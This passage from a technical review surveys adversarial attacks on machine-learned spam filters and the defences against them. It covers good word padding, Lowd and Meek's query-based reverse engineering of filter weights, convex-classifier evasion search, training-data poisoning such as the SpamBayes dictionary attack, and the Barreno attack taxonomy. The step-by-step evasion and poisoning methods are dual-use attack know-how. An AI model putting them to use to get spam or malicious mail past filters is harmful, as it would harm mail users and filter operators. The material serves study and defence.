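They tested this by splitting their 10,000 test messages in half. In the first half, they padded each spam message with random words from a list of 1,000 good words until it got past the filter. If 100 words weren't enough, they left the message as it was. Stopping as soon as a message passed kept the padding short, which gave the filter less to learn from. They then added these 5,000 messages, correctly labelled, to the original 500,000 and retrained the filter. Because 5,000 messages would have little effect among so many, they tried adding between one and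 100 copies of each.

On the second half, before retraining, the padding made Naive Bayes block 63% less spam than usual under First-N Words and 87% less under Best-N Words. Maxent blocked over 99% less under either attack. After retraining, only one of the four combinations of filter and attack still showed a loss, of 0.15%. In the other three, the filters blocked slightly more spam than before the attack, and they blocked no less unpadded spam.

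These results are about as good as a defence can get, partly because the set-up favoured it. Lowd and Meek chose the number of copies that gave the best performance on the test data, so the figures are somewhat flattering. More importantly, although the padding differed from message to message, the spammer in the experiment drew it from the same 1,000 words before and after retraining. Lowd and Meek openly "assume (and hope!)" that a filter can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. Finding a new First-N list takes only 3,000 or 4,000 test messages, so it isn't obvious that a filter that retrains once a week would be fast enough.

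Two larger or later experiments agree with theirs, within the same limit. Webb, Chitti and Pu (2006), in *An experimental evaluation of spam filter performance and robustness against attack*, used about a million messages and disguised spam by mixing in portions of legitimate mail. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, report that this disguise lowered the accuracy of the four filters tested from as high as 98% to between 50% and 75%. They also report that training on an equal mix of normal and disguised messages raised it again.

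Jorgensen and colleagues added 10 good words to half of the training spam, and three conventional filters then caught about 30% more spam under the heaviest attack. When they added 30 words, the filters began to count good words in a new message as evidence of spam. The researchers warned that retraining this way works only if later spam contains the same good words as the training spam.

### Anticipating the spammer's best move

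Retraining always comes after the attack, but Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) had already proposed, in *Adversarial Classification*, a filter that works out in advance what a spammer would do. They treated filtering as a game between two players. The spammer gains from each spam delivered and loses from each change to a message, because changes take effort and weaken the advertisement. The filter's owner gains from correct verdicts and loses from mistakes, with false positives counting much more heavily than missed spam.

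Suppose a message *x* scores above the threshold by an amount gap(*x*). The spammer wants the cheapest altered message *x*′ that gets through:

$$\min_{x'} W(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{score}(x)-\text{score}(x')\ge \text{gap}(x)$$

W is the total cost of the changes. If the cheapest disguise costs less than a delivered spam is worth, the spammer uses it, and otherwise sends the message unchanged. In the earlier example, an advertisement containing "refinance" scores 3.91, which is 1.91 above the threshold. Adding "meeting" lowers the score by 2.77, so if every added word costs the same, no disguise costs less than that one word. Finding the cheapest disguise is in general a form of the knapsack problem, for which no efficient exact method is known, but rounding the weights gives a good approximation quickly. When the spammer can only add words and each costs the same, the spammer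 can simply start with the words that lower the score most.

The filter then adjusts its estimate of what spam looks like. For any message *x*′ it receives, it adds up the probabilities of all the original spam messages that a spammer would have turned into *x*′:

$$P_A(x'\mid \text{spam})=\sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'}P(x\mid \text{spam})$$

Here A(*x*) is the message the spammer sends in place of *x*. Plain naive Bayes gives a message with both "refinance" and "meeting" a fairly harmless score of 1.14. The adjusted filter accounts for the fact that every "refinance" advertisement would now arrive with "meeting" added, so it rates the combination as much more likely to be spam.

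Dalvi and colleagues tested the idea on Ling-Spam, a public collection of 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. They set the spammer's gain from a delivered spam at 20 and the loss from each added word at 1, so the spammer could add up to 20 words. Plain naive Bayes missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. The adjusted filter missed 93. In a harder test, the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead of adding any, and naive Bayes missed 408 spam messages while the adjusted filter missed 164.

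The adjusted filter also blocked less ham, because it relies on the spammer behaving as expected. In the game, a spammer who can easily disguise an advertisement would never send it undisguised, so a message that looks like undisguised spam must be ham. This kept a couple of legitimate messages from being blocked in the experiment. The formula also implies that a lazy spammer who sent the original advertisement would get it delivered.

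Lowd and Meek raised the general form of this objection. The method assumes a spammer who knows the filter completely and always finds the best disguise, but doesn't know that the filter has adjusted to that disguise. Dalvi and colleagues accepted that in practice the players wouldn't know each other's costs, but thought rough guesses might be enough. They also assumed that the spammer had not tampered with the filter's original training data. In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (2012), Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer found conditions under which such a game has a single equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. They used these conditions to build filters, which they tested on email. The method in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (2016) is a more practical descendant. It simulates the attacks and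 retrains the filter on the results, and it works with any learning algorithm and any model of the attacker.

Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds, with the filter relearning its word weights each time, and it never reached a stable state. In one round the spammer used the strongest good words. The filter learned them as signs of spam, so in the next round the spammer switched to others. Once the first words had disappeared from spam, the filter relearned them as good, and the spammer went back to them. The experiment made several simplifications, including the assumption that the spammer always treats the filter as naive Bayes, but it suggests that a filter retrained only on recent mail can become vulnerable again to an earlier attack.

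### Judging the parts of a message separately

A good word attack works because the filter adds up the evidence from all the words in a message, so enough legitimate words like "meeting" will outweigh any spam word like "refinance". Jorgensen and colleagues' filter instead divides each message into parts, judges each part separately, and calls the message spam if any part is spam. This approach, called multiple-instance learning, came from drug research, where a molecule can take several shapes and works if any one of them fits its target.

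In their version the probability that a message is ham is the product of the probabilities that each part is ham:

$$P(\text{spam})=1-\prod_j\bigl(1-P(\text{part } j \text{ is spam})\bigr)$$

Suppose the filter gives the advertisement in a message a 95% probability of being spam and the padding 1%. The probability for the whole message is then 1 − 0.05 × 0.99, or just over 95%. It can't fall below 95%, however many good words the spammer adds to the padding.

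The defence depends on splitting each message so that the advertisement and the padding fall into different parts. Jorgensen and colleagues tried cutting messages in half, on the theory that spammers put their padding at the top or the bottom. They also sorted the words by score into spammy, neutral and hammy groups, regardless of position. Two further methods compared the whole message with an average spam and an average ham, one by projection and the other by subtraction.

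They used 36,674 messages from a public collection, divided by date into eleven sets, and trained on each set before testing on the next. For the attack, they inserted up to 500 good words into half of the spam. The table shows the share of all spam caught when each filter was adjusted so that nine out of ten messages it blocked were spam.

| Filter | No words added | 500 words added |
|---|---|---|
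| Parts by word score | 96.3% | 92.7% |
| Parts by halves | 97.2% | 67.3% |
| Parts by projection | 93.8% | 60.7% |
| Parts by subtraction | 97.4% | 56.5% |
| Logistic regression | 98.6% | 56.7% |
| Support vector machine | 98.4% | 53.1% |
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 50.0% |

Since only half of the spam had padding, the 50% for naive Bayes means nearly every padded message got through. Only sorting by word score withstood the attack well. Cutting messages in half failed once the padding was long enough to reach both halves, and it did even worse when the spammer scattered the good words through the advertisement. With three good words before and after every six words of the advertisement, the share of spam caught fell from 67.3% to 50.6%.

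The method that worked keeps good words from cancelling bad ones. Jorgensen and colleagues also tried ignoring good words altogether, by leaving out the neutral and hammy groups. The attack then had no effect, but the filter never caught more than about 76% of spam, because good words help distinguish ordinary mail from spam.

Without an attack, sorting by word score missed 3.7% of spam, compared with 1.4% for plain logistic regression. The method also has to identify spammy words before it can group them, and the experiment did not account for disguised spellings such as "vi@gra". Because one bad part is enough to mark a message as spam, the method can also block mail from Robinson's friend who forwards a spam to discuss it. When Jorgensen and colleagues gave the attacker perfect knowledge of the training data and padded all of the spam with every good word the filter used, sorting by score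 still caught 74%, while the conventional filters caught less than 6%. But it also wrongly blocked a good deal of ham, and the researchers considered all the filters defeated for practical purposes.

Unlike retraining, this defence needs no examples of the attack. The filter was trained only on ordinary spam, so a new list of good words should give a spammer little benefit, and the defence doesn't depend on retraining the filter before the spammer changes the list.

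### The cost of retraining

Retraining is nevertheless still the usual defence. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) describes periodic retraining as common practice for filters that must keep up with changing spam. Retraining requires a steady supply of new labels, which are expensive. *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* proposes avoiding this expense with a group of filters that detects when its performance is declining and retrains itself without human help.

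The fresh mail also includes whatever the attacker sends. Nelson and colleagues point out that training only on mistakes doesn't fully protect a filter, because an attacker may be able to write messages that the current filter gets wrong. In their experiments, an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes useless. When that result appeared, Mason (2008) wrote in *interesting paper*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list, that he hadn't seen spammers use attacks of this kind, so at that point the danger had been shown only in experiments.

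The features that make retraining work against good words also make it easier to exploit. Lowd and Meek got their results by counting recent messages many times over, which lets a filter unlearn an old word list quickly but gives each new message from an attacker the same extra influence. Automatic labelling adds to the problem, because if a padded "refinance" offer gets past the filter and the filter then learns it as ham, "refinance" becomes weaker evidence of spam.

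## How many test messages an attacker needs, 2005 to 2012

Lowd and Meek's word searches worked against two particular filters, but they did not establish how many test messages a search might need against another filter, or how close its result would come to the best possible disguise. Lowd and Meek (2005) turned both into mathematical questions in *Adversarial Learning*, published the same year. They called the attacker's task adversarial classifier reverse engineering (ACRE).

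### What the attacker has to find

The attacker starts with the email that makes the best sales pitch, which the filter blocks. As in Dalvi and colleagues' game, every change has a cost, and Lowd and Meek measured the total with a linear adversarial cost function:

$$a(x)=\sum_i a_i\,|x_i-x_i^a|$$

Here *x*^a is the ideal advertisement, *x* is the altered message, and *a*_i is the cost of changing feature *i* by one unit. Removing the product's name would have a higher cost than removing most other words. In the uniform version every *a*_i is 1, so the cost is the number of words the spammer adds, removes or disguises.

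The minimal adversarial cost (MAC) is the cost of the cheapest message that the filter accepts:

$$\mathrm{MAC}(c,a)=\min_{x:\,c(x)=0}a(x)$$

where *c*(*x*) = 0 means that filter *c* accepts *x*. In the earlier example, adding "meeting" gets the "refinance" offer delivered, so under uniform costs the MAC is 1.

An attacker who doesn't know the weights can't calculate the MAC, but can send membership queries, which are test messages that reveal only the filter's verdict. The attacker also starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts. A class of filters is ACRE learnable if some algorithm always finds a lowest-cost accepted message with a polynomial number of queries. The query count must be polynomial in the number of features and in the length of a full description of the filter and the two starting messages. (Polynomial means growth like *n* or *n*², unlike 2ⁿ,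 which doubles with every added feature.) The class is ACRE *k*-learnable if, within the same limit on queries, some algorithm always finds an accepted message that costs at most *k* times the minimum. With *k* = 2 and uniform costs, the spammer never makes more than twice as many changes as necessary.

The attacker doesn't have to learn the whole filter to do this. Someone selling mortgages needs to know how it treats newsletters or family letters only if those messages help to find a disguise that leaves the advertisement mostly intact. If every change to the advertisement were equally acceptable, the attacker would need no queries, because the accepted message already in hand would be as good as any other.

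If a filter accepts exactly two messages and the attacker knows the one that is less useful to them, they can find the other only by a lucky guess or an exhaustive search. A rule that blocks messages containing one word and a second word but not a third is easy to work out. The attacker starts from a blocked message and reverses each feature in turn, removing a word that is present or adding one that is absent. If the changed message gets through, that feature is part of the rule. With *n* features this takes *n* test messages. Filters that add up token weights are harder to work out, and how much harder depends on whether the attacker can change a feature by a fractional amount.

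### When a feature can take any value

Suppose the filter multiplies each word's weight by the amount of that word in the message, and the amount can be any number. The threshold is 2, and the weights are 3.91 for "refinance", −2.77 for "meeting" and −0.5 for "Thursday". The advertisement contains one "refinance" and scores 3.91. The attacker also has a legitimate message with one "meeting" and one "Thursday".

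The attacker begins with a search like FindWitness, but starts from the blocked message, to find a sign witness, a pair of messages that differ in one feature and get different verdicts. Adding "Thursday" lowers the score to 3.41, and the filter still blocks the message. Adding "meeting" lowers it to 0.64, and the message gets through, which proves that "meeting" has a negative weight. Multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number changes no verdict, so the attacker can call this weight −1 and measure the others against it.

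A binary search then finds the boundary. With half a "meeting" the message scores 2.03 and the filter blocks it, and with three quarters it scores 1.33 and gets through. Halving the interval further leads to 0.51 of a "meeting", where the score is almost exactly 2. The attacker then adds one whole "meeting", which puts the message below the threshold by a known distance, the weight of one "meeting".

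From there the attacker measures every other word with a line search, changing its amount until the filter blocks the message. For "refinance" this takes an extra 0.71, so its weight is 1/0.71, or 1.41, times that of "meeting", with the opposite sign. The amount of "Thursday" has to fall by 5.54, so its weight is 0.18 times that of "meeting". The theory allows the resulting negative amount, although a real email can't contain one. Each line search increases the change exponentially until the filter's verdict changes, then repeatedly halves the range, so it needs few queries even for very large or very small weights.

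Finally, the attacker picks the word with the most weight per unit of cost. Suppose changing "refinance" costs 5 per unit, because the offer depends on it, and changing any other word costs 1. "Refinance" then gives 0.28 units of weight per unit of cost, "Thursday" 0.18 and "meeting" 1. The attacker goes back to the original advertisement and adds only "meeting", using one more line search to find that 0.69 of it is enough. Changing other words as well would achieve the same reduction at a higher cost.

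Lowd and Meek proved that, for any ε above zero, this method uses a polynomial number of queries to come within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum cost. Getting within 1% of the minimum rather than 10% takes a few more halvings in each search.

### When a word is either present or absent

Like SpamBayes, Lowd and Meek's filters recorded only whether a word appeared. A spammer can add or remove only whole words, so the attacker can't steer a message to the exact boundary between spam and legitimate mail. Some words may also have no sign witness, a pair of messages that differ only in that word and that the filter classifies differently.

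Suppose a filter has a threshold of 15 and knows three spammy words that weigh 4, 6 and 10, plus "hello", which weighs 0.5. The spammy words can add up to 0, 4, 6, 10, 14, 16 or 20. The closest total below 15 is 14, and adding 0.5 to it doesn't reach the threshold, so "hello" never changes a verdict. If the threshold is 14 instead, a message with the words that weigh 4 and 10 scores exactly 14, and adding "hello" gets it blocked. The number of possible combinations grows from eight for three words to more than 10³⁰ for 100 words. Deciding whether some of the numbers in a set add up to a given target is called the subset sum problem. It is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. Lowd and Meek used this problem to prove that finding out whether a word has a sign witness is also NP-complete.

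A spammer doesn't need this knowledge. Lowd and Meek's algorithm starts with the accepted message and gradually makes it more like the advertisement. It tries undoing each difference between the two and keeps the change if the filter still accepts the message. It then tries replacing any two of the remaining differences with a single new one. It stops when neither step works any more.

Suppose the search has restored the whole "refinance" offer and is left with five added words: "lunch" (−0.9), "agenda" (−0.7), "minutes" (−0.6), "Thursday" (−0.5) and "regards" (−0.4). The message scores 0.81. Removing "Thursday" and then "regards" raises the score to 1.71, which the filter still accepts, but removing any of the other three would take it above 2. The algorithm then tries swaps. Replacing both "agenda" and "minutes" with "meeting" lowers the score to 0.24, so "lunch" can be removed too. This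 leaves one added word, which is the minimum.

The search can also stop too early. For example, with a filter that lacks "meeting", a version of the offer with three added words that weigh −0.65 each would score 1.96 and get through. Two words that weigh −1 each would be enough instead, but the algorithm can't reach them. Replacing two of the three words with one of the stronger ones gives a score of 2.26, which the filter blocks, so the spammer is left with three added words.

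It can't get worse than twice the minimum, for a reason that takes only a few lines. Let *G* be the reduction in score that the advertisement needs, and *m* the smallest number of changes that can achieve it. The strongest of those *m* changes must contribute at least *G*/*m*. Now suppose the algorithm stopped with more than 2*m* changes. It can't undo any of them, so leaving one out gives a total reduction of less than *G*, spread over at least 2*m* changes. Two of these must together contribute less than *G*/*m*. But then the strongest change from the best disguise could replace both of them, and the algorithm would not have stopped. (The full proof also deals with changes that the two disguises have in common.)

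The guarantee covers only uniform costs. It doesn't hold for a spammer who would rather add ten words than disguise the product's name.

### The experiment on Hotmail mail

Lowd and Meek tested the Boolean algorithm on the naive Bayes and maxent filters from their good word study. The attacker could use one of three word lists: 23,000 dictionary words, the 1,000 English words most common in the training mail, or 1,000 random English words from the filter's vocabulary. For each filter and list, they ran the search 1,000 times, each starting from one legitimate email and one spam. Because they knew the filters' weights, they could calculate the true minimum and compare the search's results with it.

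They reduced the number of test messages the search needed without weakening its guarantee. The search kept a record of changes that had failed. It also tested far fewer pairs of changes, because a small selection of pairs is certain to include one that is no stronger than average.

| Filter and word list | Median changes | Median cost relative to minimum | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
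| Naive Bayes, dictionary | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes, common words | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Naive Bayes, random words | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maxent, dictionary | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maxent, common words | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| Maxent, random words | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

Across all six settings, the search's worst result used 1.5 times the minimum number of word changes, the same ratio as in the three-word example above. The proven limit is 2 times the minimum.

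A short word list was more efficient. Against maxent, using the whole dictionary instead of 1,000 random words let the typical spammer make two fewer changes but required 110,000 more test messages. Maxent was again easier to attack than naive Bayes, against which the slowest searches ended with more than 700 changes, leaving little of the original advertisement.

These figures leave out the runs that failed at the start. The attacker never found a witness in 16.3% of the runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% of those against maxent. Lowd and Meek let the attacker swap only words in the body of the two messages, and in these runs other features, such as those from the headers, determined the classification whatever the body contained. They thought, plausibly, that a real spammer could adjust the subject line or start again with a different pair of messages, but they didn't test this.

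Lowd and Meek designed the ACRE search to be easy to analyse rather than to use few test messages. The First-N search needed only 3,083 test messages against the same naive Bayes filter, and an attacker can reuse its word list for other advertisements. The ACRE search disguises only one advertisement, but the disguise is guaranteed to be close to the best.

### Evading a filter without reconstructing it

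Lowd and Meek's continuous method measures every weight before it chooses a word, which in effect reconstructs the filter. In *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) showed that an attacker does not need to reconstruct the filter. Blaine Nelson also led the SpamBayes study described earlier, but this work does not involve the filter's training. A longer version, *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), appeared in a journal in 2012.

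Their results cover filters for which either the blocked messages or the accepted ones form a convex set. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A linear filter cuts the space of messages in two with a flat boundary, so both sides are convex. The results also cover detectors that draw a sphere around normal activity and treat everything outside it as suspicious.

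The simpler case is a convex blocked set. When the cost is the weighted sum of the changes to the advertisement, the messages with cost at most *C* form a diamond centred on the advertisement in two dimensions. With *D* features, the shape has 2*D* corners, and each corner changes just one feature, up or down. If the filter blocks every corner, it also blocks everything between them because the blocked set is convex, so no disguise has a cost of *C* or less. If it accepts a corner, the attacker has a working disguise at cost *C*.

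The attacker can therefore run a binary search on the cost itself. Starting from a cost *C*⁺ known to be too low and a cost *C*⁻ known to be enough, the attacker tests the corners at √(*C*⁺*C*⁻), moves one of the two bounds, and repeats. To get within a factor 1 + ε of the minimum this takes

$$L=\left\lceil\log_2\frac{\log_2(C^-/C^+)}{\log_2(1+\varepsilon)}\right\rceil$$

rounds. When one corner gets through, the attacker can also drop every direction that the filter still blocked at that cost, because convexity means it blocks all cheaper changes in that direction too.

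With 1,000 features, starting bounds that differ by a factor of 64 and a target of 1% above the minimum, *L* is 9. The search then needs at most 2,000 × 9 = 18,000 queries. Nelson and colleagues reduced the worst case with a mixed strategy. It runs about √*L* steps of the binary search in one direction before it checks the others, so that each round either narrows the range a lot or eliminates at least one direction. The limit becomes

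$$L+\bigl(2\lceil\sqrt{L}\,\rceil+1\bigr)\cdot 2D$$

or 14,009 queries in this example. (If 10% above the minimum is close enough, *L* is only 6 and the plain search has the lower limit, at 12,000 against 14,006.) For a linear filter the attacker can ignore up to half of the directions, since the accepted message shows which way to move each feature. They also proved that no method can guarantee success against every filter with a convex blocked set in fewer than *D* queries, or 1,000 here.

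A spammer who can't change the link in an advertisement gives it an infinite cost and leaves it out of the search. Features with zero cost are a worse problem. A zero-cost disguise might exist at any distance from the advertisement, so the search is no longer guaranteed to find a disguise with close to the minimum cost.

If only the accepted set is convex, testing the diamond's corners isn't enough, because the diamond can touch the accepted set along an edge or a face. Nelson and colleagues' method takes random walks inside the accepted set and repeatedly cuts away the parts that are too far from the message the attacker wants to send. The number of queries it needs is polynomial, on the order of *D*⁵ ignoring logarithmic factors, but with 1,000 features that is about 10¹⁵ messages, too many for a spammer to send. An attacker facing a linear filter doesn't need this method, because the blocked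 set is convex too.

Changing the measure of cost can make the problem much harder still. Suppose the cost is ordinary straight-line distance and the blocked set is convex. Then any method needs, in the worst case, at least

$$\left(\frac{(1+\varepsilon)^2}{(1+\varepsilon)^2-1}\right)^{(D-2)/2}$$

queries. For 100 features and a result within 10% of the minimum, that is more than 10³⁷. This gives a filter's owner little comfort, though. Adding up the changes is the natural way to measure edits to an email, and the attacker decides what counts as a cost.

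Evading a filter can be easier than reverse engineering it. Many different filters may be consistent with the responses the attacker has seen so far, and the attacker needs only one message that would get past all of them with little change to the original spam. Reconstructing the boundary requires telling those filters apart, which for convex sets in general takes a number of queries exponential in the number of features. For the linear filters that most spam research of the time dealt with, however, reconstruction takes no more queries than evasion, according to *Classifier Evasion* (2011), a paper on open problems by the same group.

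Vorobeychik and Li later concluded that an attacker can efficiently copy any filter, convex or not, that its owner could efficiently learn. The attacker collects messages with the filter's verdicts and trains a filter of the same type on them. In their tests on email from the energy company Enron, this worked for naive Bayes and worked better for support vector machines, which were also the more accurate filters. This conclusion is compatible with the earlier one, though it looks like the opposite, because the two use different standards. Vorobeychik and Li's copy has to agree with the original on nearly all mail of the usual kind, but it may still be wrong about the odd messages a spammer would write.

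### What a mail system hides

These proofs all assume that the attacker can choose any combination of features and immediately get a correct answer from a filter that doesn't change. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) pointed out in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that an attacker has to send actual emails, which the filter turns into features. Even an attacker who knows how the filter does this may not be able to write an email with exactly the features a query needs. Rspamd, for example, counts combinations of nearby words, so inserting one word changes several features at once, and which ones change depends on where the word goes.

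How much this hurts the attacker depends on how freely they can still choose test messages. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (2026) compares a learner who can query any point with one who can query only points from a fixed sample. The first learner's error in locating a linear boundary can shrink exponentially with the number of queries. In the worst case, the second needs roughly ten times as many queries to make the error ten times smaller. A spammer is somewhere between the two, because they can write as many emails as they like but can't directly control the headers that receiving servers add.

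The experiment on Hotmail mail suggests that hidden features make evasion harder but not impossible. The attacker could change only a small share of the filter's 290,000 features and still found a disguise in most runs. Up to 27.6% of runs failed, which gives a rough idea of how much harder evasion becomes.

### Slow answers and limits on mail

If the filter answers slowly, the search time depends on the number of rounds rather than the number of messages. In the example with 1,000 features, the plain corner search can send all the tests for one cost together, so it needs nine rounds of up to 2,000 messages. With an hour's delay per round, it would finish in nine hours. The mixed strategy uses fewer messages but has to wait for answers more often, so a spammer with slow feedback might prefer the plain search. Missing answers are more dangerous than slow ones, because if a test message gets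 lost and the spammer assumes that the filter blocked it, the search can discard the best direction.

More detailed feedback would help the attacker a great deal. *Classifier Evasion* notes that if a linear filter reveals its score, the attacker can recover the whole filter with *D* + 1 queries by solving a set of linear equations. In the running example, the offer scores 3.91 without "meeting" and 1.14 with it, and the difference is the word's exact weight. A filter that writes its scores into the headers of delivered mail would let anyone with an account work out its weights.

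Mail services also limit how much an account can receive. Google Workspace accounts can receive up to 60 messages a minute, 3,600 an hour and 86,400 a day, and an account that exceeds a limit usually gets no new mail for about 24 hours. At the highest permitted rate, a search with 9,000 queries would take two and a half hours, one with 261,000 about three days, and the longest in Lowd and Meek's experiment 75 days. Google limits sending as well, but a spammer can send the tests from somewhere else and divide them among many receiving accounts. The limits would slow a typical search but not prevent it. If the service trains a personal filter for each user, however, the spammer learns only how it filters mail to the test accounts, and it may filter the victim's mail differently.

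Attracting attention is probably the greater risk. Nelson and colleagues admit that their searches are not covert, since every query is a variation on the advertisement the attacker wants to send. A defender who recognises the pattern could block the accounts or, as Huang and colleagues suggest, send back misleading answers. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes a defence that links each query to similar earlier ones, though for classifiers other than spam filters. The attacks it considers took 6,721 queries on average, and an attacker who spread them out to avoid detection would have needed an average of 333 days for one success. The method might work less well on email, where newsletters and ordinary spam campaigns also produce long series of nearly identical messages.

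In one respect, real attackers have an easier task than the theory assumes. Huang and colleagues observe that a spammer doesn't need the best possible disguise, or proof of being close to it, and can stop at the first version that sells. The lower limit of *D* queries applies only to attackers who insist on a guarantee. So a proof that near-optimal evasion takes too many queries doesn't show that a filter is safe from a spammer who will settle for less. In 2011 Huang and colleagues knew of no proven defence against evasion.

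### A filter that changes during the search

Lowd and Meek ended their paper by asking whether the knowledge that defeats a filter today would still be useful tomorrow. Their proofs don't settle the question, and neither do those of Nelson and colleagues, because both assume that the filter doesn't change while the attacker is testing it. A binary search relies on its earlier results remaining true. If the filter retrains halfway through and the word "meeting" loses half its weight, an amount of change to the message that was enough to evade the filter on Monday may be too little by Thursday, and the search will keep narrowing a range that no longer contains the minimum change needed.

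The median searches in the experiment could have finished before a filter's weekly retraining, even at the sending rate Google allows one account, but the longest could not. Variety among filters should also help defenders. *Query complexity of adversarial attacks* (2020) argues that an attacker needs many more queries when a classifier's boundary depends heavily on training data and random choices that the attacker can't see. Filters trained on one person's mail have some of this protection.

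The filter may also train on the test messages. *Classifier Evasion* considers a filter that learns all of them as spam. This might stop the attacker from finding a disguise, but many test messages are close to ordinary mail, so the filter would also begin to block ham. A filter that trains on its own verdicts instead wrongly learns the successful test messages as ham.

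## Letting spam in and blocking good mail, 2006 to 2010

In his February 2006 review, Graham-Cumming classified attacks by goal rather than method, calling those that get spam delivered type I and those that cause false positives type II.

A month later Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), at the University of California, Berkeley, published a classification that covers both. Their paper, *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, mostly discussed systems that detect network intrusions. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) revised the classification and illustrated it with attacks on a spam filter.

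### Route, harm and target

The classification sorts attacks by three properties. *Influence* is the attacker's route, either causative (through the training data) or exploratory. *Security violation* is the type of harm. An integrity attack gets spam through as false negatives, while an availability attack makes the filter unusable, usually through false positives. *Specificity* is the range of messages the attacker wants the filter to get wrong, from one chosen message (targeted) to a broad class (indiscriminate).

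The three properties are independent, so there are eight classes. The table gives the 2010 examples for the four combinations of the first two properties.

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative | Before a campaign, the attacker sends harmless-looking mail that shares words with the coming spam, and the retrained filter accepts the spam. | The attacker sends spam that also contains ordinary words, and the retrained filter blocks ordinary mail. |
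| Exploratory | The spammer changes the headers or replaces common spam words with rarer synonyms, and the filter fails to recognise the message. | The attacker sends spam with the victim's address as the sender, and the bounces and angry replies bury the victim's real mail. |

Each class then splits in two according to how specific the attack is. A spammer needs a targeted attack to get one particular advertisement through, but not if getting any one of many variants through is enough.

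The attacks in the earlier sections fit the scheme. A good word attack is an exploratory integrity attack, and Graham-Cumming's junk flood is a causative integrity attack. Stern and colleagues tested a causative availability attack by training a filter on padded spam.

Exploratory availability differs from the other attack categories, since a flood of bounces doesn't exploit anything the filter has learned. Barreno and colleagues found few such attacks on learning systems and suspected that an attacker who can't influence training has easier ways to disrupt someone's email.

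The scheme also helps distinguish poisoning from integrity attacks. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* defines poisoning as a causative attack that injects specially crafted examples into the training data. Poisoning is therefore a method, while "integrity" describes the attacker's goal, and an attack that trains a filter to accept spam is both. A good word attack is an integrity attack that involves no poisoning, and an attack that trains a filter to block ham is poisoning with a different goal.

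### Two definitions that changed

In 2006 Barreno and colleagues defined exploratory attacks as attempts to discover the state of the learner, by probing it or by offline analysis. By 2010 the term meant attacks that exploit the filter's mistakes without affecting training. A spammer who guesses good words from a newspaper and sends the spam at once discovers nothing about the filter, so this attack fits the later definition much better than the earlier one.

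In the reverse case, an attacker probes a filter only to learn about its owner. For example, the filter's reaction to certain names might reveal who writes to the owner. In 2011 Huang and colleagues added privacy to the 2006 wording as a third kind of violation, alongside integrity and availability.

The definition of an availability attack also changed. It first required so many errors of both kinds that the system became useless, so an attack that let in nearly all spam could count if it also blocked a lot of ham. In the later definition, the harm usually comes from false positives alone. This definition, which this report uses, makes the two goals easier to tell apart.

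An attacker can probe a filter to learn how to evade it, as with Lowd and Meek's word searches, or evade it without probing by using their frequency-ratio lists. An attacker could also probe a filter to plan a causative attack, for instance to find out which words it already treats as spam.

### The two games

Barreno and colleagues also described each route as a game between the attacker and the filter's owner. The exploratory game runs as follows:

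1. The owner chooses a learning procedure *H*, which turns training mail into a filter.
2. The attacker chooses a procedure *A*_E for producing the mail that the filter will face.
3. Training mail *X* arrives from a source the attacker doesn't influence, and the owner's procedure produces the filter *f* = *H*(*X*).
4. The attacker's procedure uses whatever the attacker knows or can find out about *X* and *f* to determine what kind of mail comes next. Any probing happens here.
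5. The filter classifies a sample *E* of that mail, and the players add up the cost.

The total cost to the owner is

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in E} C\bigl(x,f(x),y\bigr)$$

where *x* is a message, *y* its true label and *f*(*x*) the filter's verdict. In an integrity attack the high costs fall on spam that the filter calls ham, and in an availability attack on ham that it calls spam. In a targeted attack only a few messages have a high cost.

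In the causative game, the attacker also chooses a procedure *A*_T in the second step to shape the training mail in the third. The rest of the game is the same, but the attacker now influences both the filter and the mail it classifies. In the earlier example, adding "meeting" to the "refinance" offer is a move in the exploratory game, while getting 12 "refinance" messages counted as ham is a move in the causative game.

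The owner moves first in both games, so the attacker can respond. Dalvi and colleagues had given the owner the last move, which is one reason their adjusted filter did so well. When the filter retrains every week, the players repeat the game and remember earlier rounds, so attackers can use what they learn from one week's filter to choose the next week's training mail.

A theorem of Kearns and Li from 1993 gives a rough idea of how much influence is enough. Suppose the owner wants a filter that makes errors on at most a fraction ε of messages. In general, an attacker can prevent this by controlling a fraction β of the training examples, where

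$$\beta\ \ge\ \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

For an error rate of 1%, that is just under 1% of the training data. In the theorem, the attacker can choose the labels as well as the contents, but a spammer usually can't choose the labels.

### A dictionary in every message

Nelson and colleagues, from the same group, tested a weaker attacker against SpamBayes in 2008. The attacker tried to make the filter block ham, and could write any message body but had little control over the headers. The filter always learned the attacker's mail as spam.

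They looked for the attack message **a** that would most increase the expected score of the victim's next legitimate message **m**:

$$\max_{\mathbf a}\ \mathbb E_{\mathbf m\sim \mathbf p}\bigl[I_{\mathbf a}(\mathbf m)\bigr]$$

Here **p** describes what the attacker knows about the words in that message, and *I*_**a** is the SpamBayes score after the filter trains on **a**. SpamBayes scores each token separately, so adding one word to the attack never weakens the effect of another. Raising a token's score also never lowers a message's score. The best attack for someone who knows nothing about the victim's mail therefore includes every possible word. An English dictionary is a practical approximation, which gives the dictionary attack its name.

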